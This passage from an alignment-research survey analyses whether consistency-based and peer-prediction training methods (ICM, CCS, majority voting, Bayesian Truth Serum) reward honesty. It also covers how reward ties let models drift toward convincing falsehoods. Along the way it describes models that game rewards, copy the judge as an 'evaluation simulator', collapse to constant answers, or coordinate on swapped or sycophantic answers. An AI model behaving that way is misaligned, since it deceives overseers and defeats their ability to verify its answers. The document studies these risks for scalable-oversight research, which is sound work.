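$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all other labelled examples}) \;-\; (\text{number of contradictions})$$

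Here yᵢ is the label of claim xᵢ, P is the probability that the pretrained model gives to that label given the others, and α sets the balance between the two parts. Wen and colleagues call the first part mutual predictability, and it is high if the labels follow a pattern the model recognises. The second part counts violations of simple rules, such as the rule that two different answers to the same sum can't both be right.

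The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step, the algorithm picks a claim, gives it the label the model rates most likely, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score, and occasionally keeps one that lowers it so that it doesn't get stuck. The developers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

One of the paper's examples shows how this differs from CCS. Two claims compare how harmless honesty and lying are, one in each direction, and two more do the same for writing correct code and hacking the tests. Logic rules out labelling both a claim and its reverse true, but it still allows labels that make lying and hacking the more harmless options. The model breaks this tie using what it learned in pretraining, which makes it assign a higher probability to the labels that favour honesty and correct code.

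The results were good enough that Wen and colleagues first suspected a mistake and checked that no correct labels had leaked into training. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | Trained on supplied labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions | 78.1 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0 | 90.9 | 63.0 |
| Picking the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5 (one human rater) | 68.0 | 53.0 |
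| Guessing an author's gender | 80.5 | 79.7 | not reported |

People scored only 60% on the last task, so ICM brought out an ability that the model could not have learned from human labels. Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to train a reward model, which they then used to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. But a different reward model scored both assistants, so the comparison couldn't detect honesty or dishonesty that the scoring model missed.

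ICM fails when the model doesn't recognise the intended pattern. Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, and ICM's accuracy was no better than guessing. The search can also end up giving every claim the same label, which makes each label easy to predict from the others. Without the contradiction rule, this almost always happened on the helpfulness task but rarely on TruthfulQA.

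The opposite failure occurs when the model recognises a wrong pattern too easily. Suppose that, on 100 claims, the model can predict each true label from the others with a probability of 90%. The logarithms of these probabilities then sum to about −10.5. If labels that follow Alice's opinion are 99% predictable and contain no contradictions, their sum is about −1.0, so they score higher. ICM therefore replaces the exact tie in CCS with a preference for the more predictable labels, which may not be the true ones.

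Canavan and colleagues tested a stand-in instead of ICM, one that needs less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy. The model labels some examples, reads its own labels in the next prompt, and repeats. Neither this nor any other method they tried was reliable. One task was to recognise malicious computer commands after training on examples that were all or nearly all safe, which is what a developer looking for rare misbehaviour would have. Methods that learned from these examples ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one at most 75% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. In another test, the methods assigned about as much confidence to political value judgements as to sums.

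### When the majority vote is the answer key

Consistency can also be the reward itself in reinforcement learning. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a model write 32 solutions to each maths problem and treated the most common final answer as correct. Solutions with that answer earned a reward of 1, and the rest earned 0.

Suppose that 20 solutions end in 7 and 12 end in the correct answer, 9. The reward then favours the wrong answer. A model that always gives the right answer earns the same full reward as one whose solutions all agree on a wrong answer, like the two code reviewers who both write "correct" without looking. Once all 32 solutions end in 7, the update for that problem is zero, so nothing corrects the mistake.

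He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, describe the path to unanimity. If p is the current probability of the majority answer and β is the strength of the KL penalty, the best policy for the next round gives that answer a probability of

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

With β = 1, an answer that starts at 60% would rise to 80%, then 92%, then 97%. Real updates move the probability only part of the way each time. He and colleagues prove that it still converges to 1 if the majority answer stays the same and every update makes that answer more likely. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar proof about the model's most likely answer. Both results hold whether or not the answer is correct.

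In practice, majority voting can help at first and then fail. On two of the three training sets that Shafayat and colleagues used, it worked as well as training on correct answers. On the third and hardest, it reached about 75% of the performance that correct answers gave, peaked after 400 to 600 steps, and then collapsed. The collapsed model wrote near-random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This policy is optimal because identical answers always match the majority and so earn the full reward.

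The MASK benchmark infers beliefs from consistent answers, so by its definition the collapsed model might even count as honest.

Shafayat and colleagues found that three remedies helped. They could stop training at the peak by checking accuracy on a small set of problems with known answers, take the votes from the original model instead of the one being trained, or train only on the easiest third of the problems. Another team, He and colleagues, tuned five similar rewards based on agreement or confidence. Performance eventually got worse under nearly all settings, and even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

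The early gains need explaining, because a vote adds no information about a problem beyond what the model's own answers already contain. He et al. trained a small model on 25 problems one at a time, using a reward for confidence, and its answer changed between right and wrong on only three. On the other 22, the model became more certain of the answer it started with. But training on six problems where the reward mostly favoured wrong solutions changed the model's answers to two other problems from wrong to right.

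*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains how this can happen. Each update combines many problems, and less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a problem comes from that problem itself. The wrong votes push the model in unrelated directions and largely cancel out, while the correct ones reinforce each other. To test this, the researchers corrupted about 20% of the correct rewards in two ways and measured how well the update lined up with the uncorrupted one, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Random errors left the alignment at about 1. Errors that followed a shared rule, based on solution length, cut it to 0.29. When the shared rule corrupted 31% of the rewards, the update pointed slightly the wrong way.

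Correct answers still did better than voting over a whole run. After 20 steps, the accuracy of the model's majority answer on held-out problems rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with voting and to 84.5% with correct answers. Wilson and colleagues expect voting to do worst on widely shared misconceptions, where the errors are not independent. An evaluation simulator has the same problem. Its mistakes all come from copying the judge, so this explanation doesn't imply that they would cancel.

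### Do more logical rules help?

CCS uses only the rule that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. More rules would exclude more labellings. Suppose developers add three compound questions to the three earlier ones, each asking whether two of the statements are both true. There are 64 ways to answer all six questions, but only eight are consistent, because the answers to the simple questions fix the answers to the compound ones. Swapping every label in the true set would also be inconsistent, because "and" would then behave like "or". Burns and colleagues suggest using such conjunctions to work out which side of the probe means "true".

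A rule of arithmetic would determine the label for the sum, leaving four possible labellings. In one of these, cats aren't mammals and penguins can fly. No rule of logic excludes it, because it coherently describes a world that doesn't exist. Extra rules remove labellings that contradict themselves, but they can leave false ones that are consistent.

Other people's beliefs are a more serious rival to the truth than fiction is. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a model trained on internet text can better predict what political groups, cultures and famous people write if it represents what they believe. These beliefs would be roughly as consistent as the model's own. A careful human judge's beliefs would also agree with the truth on nearly every question that developers can check.

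*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) gives some evidence that coherence can find such beliefs. It applies ICM to opinion surveys to predict people's answers. Models that saw ICM's labels as examples scored about eight points higher than models that saw equally accurate but less coherent labels. On one of the surveys, the less coherent labels were no better than no examples. This is useful for representing a group's views, but it also means a search for coherence doesn't necessarily lead to what the model itself takes to be true.

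Burns has replied that a model may contain only a few truth-like features, in which case developers could list them and pick out the model's own beliefs. If there were eight candidates, three well-chosen questions with known answers might be enough to identify the right one. Farquhar and colleagues expect there to be far more. Even with a short list, questions with known answers might not rule out the careful judge's beliefs, which is the same problem as in ELK.

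### Could truth be the most salient pattern?

Defenders of these methods can accept the theorems and still expect the methods to work. If truth is the coherent pattern that stands out most in a model, a search will tend to find it first, even though other patterns would score equally well.

In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) define coherence as the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to all of its answers together. If the first answer has a probability of 0.5, and the second has 0.9 once the model has seen the first, the pair has a probability of 0.45. Maximising coherence is the same as finding the set of answers with the shortest description in a code based on the model's predictions. The researchers prove that, among methods of this type, starting from the probabilities closest to the process that generated the correct answers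 gives the best worst-case guarantee of accuracy. In their view, a pretrained model is the best available approximation of that process, so it already contains the supervision that seems to be missing.

The theorem explains why coherence can work, but it assumes the point in dispute, which is that the truth is the simplest answer for the model to describe. Pretraining teaches a model to predict what people write. If most text about a subject repeats the same error, that error is the simplest answer to describe, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the truth.

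The TruthfulQA result is probably the best evidence for the defenders. Its questions are about common misconceptions, so labels that followed popular belief would have scored badly, but ICM reached 90.9%. ICM came close to correct labels with a 70-billion-parameter model and fell moderately short with a smaller one, which suggests the pattern becomes easier to find as models improve. Starting the search from eight wrong labels lowered accuracy only moderately. But TruthfulQA is a public benchmark, and Wen and colleagues couldn't check whether its questions were in the pretraining data. Burns and colleagues also found that the most prominent direction in the adjusted activations often separated true statements from false ones.

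Truth isn't always the most salient feature, however. Canavan and colleagues tested the methods on statements from a fact-checking website, labeled for both accuracy and political leaning. Every method's answers matched the political label better than the accuracy label when the prompt asked about political leaning, and nearly every method's still did when the prompt asked about accuracy. The one exception combined many probes, but such combinations didn't reliably solve the other problems. Canavan and colleagues warn that failures like this could go unnoticed, because developers most need these methods for questions where they have no correct answers to check against.

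## Can comparing models' answers with each other make honesty strictly best?

Majority voting rewards a model for agreeing with itself, so it can reinforce a mistake. People who hire strangers online to label images or grade essays have a similar problem, because they can't check most of the answers. One solution is peer prediction, which rewards respondents based on how their answers compare with each other's. Well-designed versions give no reward for answering every question the same way. But without outside information, respondents who all swap "yes" and "no" throughout still score as well as they would by being honest.

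### What does paying for agreement bring out?

The simplest version, output agreement, rewards two respondents whenever their answers match. If both always say "yes", they match every time and earn the maximum reward, as the two code reviewers did by writing "correct" without looking at the code.

Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, show that respondents who start out honest can also reason their way into this. One of their examples can be adapted to an expert and a novice who review programs, of which 40% are safe, 35% have a subtle flaw and 25% have a glaring one. The expert can tell that a program is flawed, but not whether the novice would notice. The novice notices only glaring flaws, and otherwise believes that the program is probably safe.

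When the expert finds a flaw, there is a 58% chance that it is subtle and the novice will honestly say "safe". The expert therefore does better by saying "safe" too, and so says it about every program. A novice who works this out will say "safe" even when a program has a glaring flaw. The two then always agree that the program is safe, although 60% of the programs are flawed.

Waggoner and Chen prove that output agreement gives respondents a strict incentive to report only their common knowledge, meaning what both know, know that the other knows, and so on. For example, a player who recognizes a woodcock in a picture but has to match a stranger's label may type "bird". No scheme that lacks a way to verify answers can guarantee a strict incentive to report more than this, unless it assumes something about how the respondents' information is related. Nearly all such schemes also have an equilibrium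 in which everyone ignores the question, though designers can try to keep the reward for it low.

### Subtracting the agreement that means nothing

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, do this by asking each respondent several yes/no questions. In the simplest version, a respondent gains 1 point if its answer to a shared question matches another respondent's, and loses 1 point if its answer to a second question matches the other's answer to a third.

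Suppose two models would each answer "yes" half the time if honest, and their honest answers match on 80% of shared questions. Their honest answers to different questions match half the time by chance, so honest answers score 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

| What the two models do | Match on the same question | Match on different questions | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answer honestly | 80% | 50% | 0.3 |
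| Both always say "yes" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Both toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Only one swaps "yes" and "no" | 20% | 50% | −0.3 |
| Both swap "yes" and "no" | 80% | 50% | 0.3 |

Constant answers no longer earn a reward, but swapping still earns as much as honesty. Dasgupta and Ghosh acknowledge this in a footnote and call swapping "a rather unnatural, and risky, strategy". It is risky because a pair of models can't shift to it gradually from honesty without losing reward. If each model independently swaps a share s of its answers, both earn 0.3(1 − 2s)², which falls to zero at s = 0.5 before it rises again.

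A few trusted raters can help. Suppose 5% of comparisons are with a rater who is always honest and whose answers match the models' honest answers 80% of the time. If all the models say "yes" to everything, a model that switches to honest answers earns 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015 instead of 0, so constant answers are no longer an equilibrium. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that any share of trusted raters, however small, has this effect, even if the scheme doesn't know who they are.

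The trusted raters also break the tie between honesty and swapping, because a group that swaps everything now earns 0.27, while an honest group still earns 0.3. But if one model in the swapping group becomes honest, it earns −0.27. Swapping is therefore still an equilibrium, and a group that has reached it could stay there.

### Strong and weak truthfulness

*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) defines two levels of guarantee, and calls a scheme strongly truthful if the honest equilibrium gives a strictly higher reward than any other. Researchers usually leave complete relabellings, such as swapping "yes" and "no", out of this comparison. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) can therefore describe Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme as strongly truthful for two possible answers and positively correlated respondents, despite the tie in the table.

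Informed truthfulness is a weaker condition, requiring that no equilibrium earns a higher reward than honesty and that honesty earns strictly more than answering without looking at the task. A respondent who looks and then misreports may still earn as much as an honest one.

Some schemes with several questions make honesty a dominant strategy, according to *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019), while the best schemes with a single question were only informed-truthful at the time. Liu and colleagues' surrogate scoring rules also make honesty dominant. They treat another respondent's report as a noisy answer key, estimate its error rates from many questions and correct the score for them. The scheme still needs to know which answer is more often true to recognise a group that swaps the two answers, so it can't do this if each is true half the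 time.

### Bayesian Truth Serum

Dražen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum, published in 2004, needs only one question. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how the others will answer. The score rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted:

$$\text{score} = \log\frac{\bar x_a}{\bar y_a} + \sum_k \bar x_k \log\frac{y_k}{\bar x_k}$$

Here a is the respondent's answer, x̄ₖ is the share of the group that gave answer k, ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and yₖ is the respondent's own prediction. The second part of the score is highest when the prediction is exactly right.

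*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of asking whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 80% of respondents wrongly say "yes" and expect 95% to say the same. The other 20% know that the capital is Harrisburg, and correctly expect 80% to get it wrong. The geometric mean of the predictions for "no" is only about 6.6%, so "no" is surprisingly common at 20%. Respondents who say "no" score 1.11, and those who say "yes" score −0.28.

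The scheme relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Someone who holds an opinion will then expect it to be more common than the rest of the group predicts, and so expect the honest answer to score best. Prelec proves that honest answering is an equilibrium in a large group whose members start from the same prior and update it rationally. A group scores zero if everyone gives the same answer and fully expected it, but a group that inverts every answer still scores the same as an honest one.

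*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) used this score as the reward for a model with 3 billion parameters. After a user had stated an opinion, the model answered each true/false question 64 times, and these replies formed the group. The user's opinion changed the model's answer on 23% of questions before training and 4% after. Accuracy when the user had stated an opinion rose from 80% to 93%, although the reward did not use the correct answers.

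Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that the reward can't distinguish telling the truth from inverting it. They argue that the starting model determines which of the two training produces, because it already answers mostly honestly and mixing the two earns less than doing either consistently. A second weakness, shared with majority voting, is that the model isn't updated when a group is unanimous. In two of their runs, the model collapsed into giving the same answer with or without the user's opinion.

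The theory explains only some of the results. On the same questions, three of the five models tested showed no significant change. Rewarding only the predictions, regardless of the answer, still reduced the first model's sycophancy by 14 percentage points, compared with 19 for the full score. Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, a variant that makes honesty a strict equilibrium even in small groups, did not significantly reduce sycophancy. The researchers trained each configuration only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

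### Can a weak model score stronger ones?

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to free-form answers. A small model, called the expert, estimates how likely it is that one participant (the target) would write its answer. The expert then reads another participant's answer (the source) and makes a new estimate. The source earns

$$\log P(\text{target's answer} \mid \text{source's answer}) - \log P(\text{target's answer})$$

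The source earns log 2, or about 0.69, if its answer raises the estimate from 10% to 20%, and loses the same amount if its answer lowers the estimate from 10% to 5%. The expert can be rewarded with a strictly proper scoring rule, though it wasn't trained in the experiments.

Their first theorem assumes that all participants and experts share the same prior. Honesty is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives a higher average reward, though others may give the same.

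The second theorem allows priors to differ if they all come from one population and don't differ too much. With enough participants and experts, honesty is an approximate equilibrium, meaning that a participant who lies while the others are honest gains at most a small amount ε. The numbers needed may be very large. Suppose there are four possible answers, the paper's two measures of variation both equal 1, and developers want ε = 0.1 with 95% confidence. The formula requires about 1,500 participants and 1,500 experts. Even then, the theorem only limits the gain from lying and doesn't ensure that honesty earns more.

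The main training experiment used four copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one instructed to deceive, and a single expert with 135 million parameters. Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8B model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer those with high peer-prediction scores over those with low ones. This restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than ratings from a 7-billion-parameter judge model.

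Qiu and colleagues also tested how well the scores identified participants instructed to deceive. Language-model judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than 100-fold. They suggest that a weak expert depends more on the source because it can't work out the answer itself, so an honest source helps it more and a deceptive one does more damage.

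However, detecting deception is easier than detecting mistakes. The table shows the correlation between a score and whether the answer was correct, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

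Correlations with a right-or-wrong outcome tend to be low, but that doesn't explain why they turn negative for larger experts. The results also depend on subject. Across categories of questions, average scores rose with accuracy in mathematics (0.80) and physics (0.75), but not in the humanities (0.02), and they fell with accuracy in general knowledge (−0.56). Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing an expert by testing candidates on questions with known answers. That is sensible, but the expert chosen this way may not be the best one for questions that nobody can answer.

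Deceptive answers can also score higher than honest ones when enough participants are deceptive. With four participants and a 7B expert, this happened once at least two were deceptive. With a 0.36B expert, honest answers mostly still scored higher, though results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

### Do shared errors defeat the method?

Peer prediction needs respondents whose agreement comes from the truth, or at least from what each one believes. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they may agree for other reasons. In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* (ICML 2026), Liu had four models judge 871 code-review items and combined their votes in several ways. Every version of Bayesian Truth Serum was about one point less accurate than a plain majority vote, though the versions reduced calibration error by 21% to 32%. Liu attributes the lower accuracy to shared pretraining,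 and adds that the models aren't strategic agents with coherent beliefs.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found the same dependence in five open models from three families. When several of them got a problem from a set of competition mathematics wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. The researchers also showed models strings of random characters and made them choose A, B, C or D. The strings gave no basis for choosing, but some pairs of models still had correlations as high as 0.35. On 35 very hard yes/no questions, the surprisingly popular answer was wrong 80% of the time.

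Defenders can point out that both studies used the scores to combine votes and didn't train models on them, so neither tested the incentive. Qiu and colleagues repeated their deception test with equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants from three model families, and small experts still did well. This suggests that the method doesn't simply reward whatever most participants say.

Another reply is that a shared mistake needn't be dishonest. If every model believes that Philadelphia is the capital, "yes" is the honest answer, and a scheme that rewards honesty should reward it. Mytsyk and colleagues accept that their reward would preserve the error where a model's beliefs are wrong.

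This reply works only if the models have nothing else to coordinate on. Suppose every question comes with a user's opinion, which is "yes" half the time. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme, two models that repeat the opinion give the same answer to every shared question and to half the pairs of different questions. They score 0.5, compared with 0.3 for honesty. Bayesian Truth Serum gives no reward for repeating the opinion once the models predict that others will do it, because the answer is then no more common than predicted.

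A subtler cue would be each model's own estimate of what most people believe. If these estimates are more informative about each other than the models' beliefs about the truth are, reporting them can score higher than honesty, even under Bayesian Truth Serum. This is a realistic concern, because Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that models predict the crowd's answers much better than they judge their own correctness. The proofs exclude it by assumption. For instance, Liu and colleagues assume that respondents' information is independent once the truth is fixed. They note that if respondents have such side information, no scheme can guarantee honest predictions without the true answers.

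Denisov-Blanch and colleagues expect better results from models with separate training data or objectives, or from access to outside evidence. But if developers can check some answers, they may not need peer prediction. Suppose they check a random 5% of answers, give 1 point for each correct one, and give a fixed score for every unchecked answer. A model that is 90% sure of "yes" gets 0.045 points on average from the checks if it says "yes", and 0.005 if it says "no". The difference of 0.04 is small, but it doesn't depend on other models' answers.

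Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checks as too wasteful, but Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) later showed in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that random checks give stronger incentives than a large set of peer-prediction schemes while using fewer checked answers. Their main example was students grading each other's work, where a teaching assistant can check any assignment. But when a model knows more than its developers, the checks can cover only questions people can answer, and an evaluation simulator would pass all of those.

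## What does training do among answers that earn the same reward?

When honest and dishonest answers earn the same reward, which kind a model learns depends on the starting model and details of the learning algorithm. With a KL penalty, ideal training keeps tied answers in the proportions they had at the start. Without the penalty, training tends to turn a small initial lead into a large one, and chance can change which answer leads.

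### Flat regions

Suppose a model answers a question honestly 30% of the time, gives a convincing falsehood 20% of the time and gives an obviously bad answer 50% of the time. The judge gives the first two a reward of 1 and the bad answer 0, so the average reward is 0.5. The average rises to 1 once the model stops giving bad answers, whether the remaining answers are all honest, all convincing falsehoods or a mixture.

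Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove the general result that every policy that gives only accepted answers is optimal, however it divides its probability among them. A set of policies with the same average reward is called a flat region, because moving within it does not change the reward that training measures.

Flat regions also exist among a network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. Many settings of the weights produce the same answers to every training question but different answers to other questions. When all the labels are correct, the direct translator and the evaluation simulator are in the same flat region.

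### What equal rewards do to the update

GRPO belongs to a family called policy-gradient methods. In the simplest model of how they work, each answer i has an adjustable score z, and its probability p is proportional to e^z. On average, training changes the score at the rate

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where r is the answer's reward and r̄ is the policy's average reward. The factor p appears because the model learns only from answers it actually gives, so common answers get more updates.

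If the model gives only the honest answer and the falsehood, both rewards equal the average, so the expected change is zero. A GRPO group with identical rewards produces no update, as in the first section's example with eight answers.

Equal rewards have a different effect while the model still gives some bad answers. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive how the ratio between two answers changes:

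$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

Here a is the advantage, the answer's reward minus the average. In the example, both accepted answers have an advantage of 0.5, so the honest answer gets a push of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and the falsehood gets 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. The honest answer pulls further ahead although the judge likes both equally. Following the equation as the bad answers disappear gives these shares:

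| Bad answers | Honest answers | Convincing falsehoods | Honest answers per falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.5 |
| 10% | 62.3% | 27.7% | 2.2 |
| 1% | 81.9% | 17.1% | 4.8 |
| 0.1% | 92.7% | 7.2% | 12.8 |

If the falsehood had started at 30% and the honest answer at 20%, the two columns would be swapped.

This concentration also depends on the update rule, although Sinha and colleagues consider it an unavoidable result of maximising expected reward. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses a rule that penalises each update for moving away from the previous policy. The rule multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that depends only on that answer's advantage, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The probabilities of answers with the same reward therefore grow at the same rate, and their ratio stays at 3 to 2.

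### What a KL penalty preserves

The KL penalty is the usual cost in RLHF for moving away from the reference model. For one question, training with this penalty looks for the policy π that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)R(y) - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where π₀ is the reference model, R is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the standard solution. Adding a multiplier λ for the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1, and setting the derivative for each answer to zero, gives

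$$R(y) - \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right] + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for π gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

The best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that depends only on the reward. Answers with the same reward get the same factor, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. With β = 0.2, a reward of 1 gives a factor of e⁵, or about 148.

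| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | Probability × factor | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 30% | 1 | 44.5 | 59.6% |
| Convincing falsehood | 20% | 1 | 29.7 | 39.7% |
| Obviously bad | 50% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7% |

Training nearly eliminates the bad answer but makes the falsehood twice as common. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves the same for REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. If training with a KL penalty converges, equally rewarded answers keep their initial proportions.

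The formula describes the policy that the KL penalty favours, but a long training run may not reach it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested very simple language models that choose each symbol by looking only at the previous one. These models can't represent the ideal policy exactly, but from all eight starting models, KL-penalised training ended much further from it than necessary, with almost no variety left in the outputs. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) ran larger experiments, in which GRPO with a KL penalty improved for a while but eventually collapsed too.

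### The price of breaking the tie

The same formula shows how large a reward gap honesty needs. If the honest answer earns Δ more than the falsehood, their ratio is multiplied by e^(Δ/β). Moving from 3:2 to 99:1 means multiplying it by 66, which requires

$$\Delta = \beta\ln 66 = 0.2 \times 4.19 \approx 0.84$$

This is nearly as large as the difference between a good answer and an obviously bad one. The gap is larger if the reference model gives the falsehood a higher probability than the truth, and smaller if the penalty is weaker.

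| Honest answers to falsehoods at the start | Gap needed for 99:1, β = 0.2 | Gap needed for 99:1, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 3:2 | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| 1:1 | 0.92 | 0.23 |
| 1:9 | 1.36 | 0.34 |
| 1:99 | 1.84 | 0.46 |

A weaker penalty also magnifies the effect of the judge's mistakes. If the judge scores the falsehood 0.1 points higher, a starting ratio of 3:2 between true and false answers becomes about 0.9:1 with β = 0.2 and about 1:99 with β = 0.02.

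Developers could create the gap with random audits that penalise falsehoods. Suppose they check a share q of the answers, catch a falsehood with probability d when they check it, and wrongly condemn an honest answer with probability e. If the penalty is L points, the reward gap is

$$\Delta = qL(d-e)$$

With 5% of answers checked, an 80% chance of catching a falsehood and no false alarms, the gap is 0.04L. For the gap to reach 0.84, the penalty has to be about 21 points, on a scale where a good answer earns 1. A false-alarm rate of 5% raises this to about 22. If the auditors flag honest answers as often as falsehoods, no penalty is large enough. The undetectable diamond swap poses this problem because auditors who can't recognise the swap can't tell which answer to penalise.

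GRPO makes large, rare penalties less useful than this arithmetic suggests, because it divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. If seven answers earn 1 and an audit penalises the eighth, the eighth gets a normalised advantage of about −2.6 whether the penalty is 2 points or 21. Penalties would also be missing from most groups. If 40% of answers are falsehoods and the audit catches 4% of them, only about 12% of groups of eight include a penalised answer. Checking more answers would therefore help more than raising the penalty.

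### Why a small gap teaches slowly

A reward can favour honesty and still have little effect within a realistic training run. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that policy-gradient training progresses slowly if the reward model gives the starting policy's answers very similar scores, because the objective is then nearly flat. Reward variance measures how similar the scores are. It is the average squared distance between an answer's reward and the policy's average reward.

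Suppose a model gives 60% honest answers and 40% falsehoods. One judge scores them 1 and 0, and another scores them 1 and 0.99. Both judges always rank the honest answers first, so both would get a perfect score on a test of ranking accuracy. But the reward variance is 0.24 with the first judge and 0.000024 with the second. The paper concludes that a more accurate reward model doesn't necessarily train a policy better, and that the best choice depends on the policy, because the same reward model can separate one policy's answers well and another's poorly.

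GRPO's normalisation partly offsets this problem. In a group with four rewards of 1 and four of 0.99, the normalised advantages are +1 and −1, the same as for rewards of 1 and 0. But normalisation also enlarges equally small scoring errors. If a reward model scores convincing falsehoods 0.01 higher than honest answers because of their style, training on a group with only these two kinds of answer pushes the model towards falsehood as strongly as if the gap were 1.

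A model that has stopped giving the honest answer is harder to correct. Lochab and colleagues point out that an answer gets almost no direct learning signal once its probability is well below one over the group size. If the honest answer has fallen to 0.1%, fewer than 1% of groups of eight sampled answers will contain it. A developer who adds audits at that point may make honesty strictly optimal in theory, but training will rarely sample an honest answer to reward.

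### What moves a policy across a flat region?

Without a KL penalty, nothing pulls the policy back to its starting proportions of equally rewarded answers. Many current methods for training reasoning models leave the penalty out, so accidental influences can have lasting effects.

Sampling noise can favor one kind of rewarded answer over another. A group of eight answers might contain two honest ones, three falsehoods and three bad ones, even if the model gives more honest answers than falsehoods on average. Each of the five accepted answers gets the same positive advantage, so the falsehoods get more total reinforcement and become more likely to appear in later groups. Rad and colleagues compare this to genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene variant is in a small population. The fluctuations shrink with the square root of the group size, so quadrupling the group size halves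 them.

Lochab and colleagues simulated a policy with three correct answers that started out equally likely. GRPO concentrated on one of them, and chance determined which. Sinha and colleagues found something similar on a grid with four equally rewarded regions, where GRPO put most of the probability on one region even with a bonus for exploration. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* states a theorem that this concentration happens with probability 1, but the simulations are better evidence for now because a step in the proof fails when the two leading answers are equally likely.

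Both teams propose ways to preserve variety, but these would not protect honesty. Lochab and colleagues add a term that spreads probability evenly over all accepted answers, and Sinha and colleagues divide each answer's reward by how often the answer occurs. If the judge accepts one honest answer and one convincing falsehood, either method would push the model toward giving each one half the time, so a model that started out 99% honest would become less honest.

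Errors in the reward can move the policy too. Rad and colleagues summarise a checker by how often it approves good answers minus how often it approves bad ones. If a judge approves 80% of honest answers and 80% of falsehoods, the difference is zero, and only chance can make one kind of answer more common than the other. If it approves 80% of honest answers and 70% of falsehoods, training slowly favours honesty. If those rates are reversed, training favours falsehoods. Rad and colleagues tested this by adding errors to the checks on a small model's Python programs. Accuracy rose when the difference was positive and fell when it was negative. Random errors therefore preserve a tie only if they affect both kinds of answer equally.

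Because questions share the same weights, an update on one can also change the answers to others, as it did with majority voting. Huang and colleagues estimate the effect on answer i of an update based on answer j as

$$\Delta\log p_i \approx \eta A_j\,(U_i \cdot U_j)$$

where η is the learning rate, A is the advantage of answer j, and each U lists how small changes in the weights would affect the log-probability of that answer. The dot product is positive if the same changes make both answers more likely. When Huang and colleagues compared correct solutions to maths problems, solutions that used the same method reinforced each other much more than solutions that used different methods, some of which suppressed each other.

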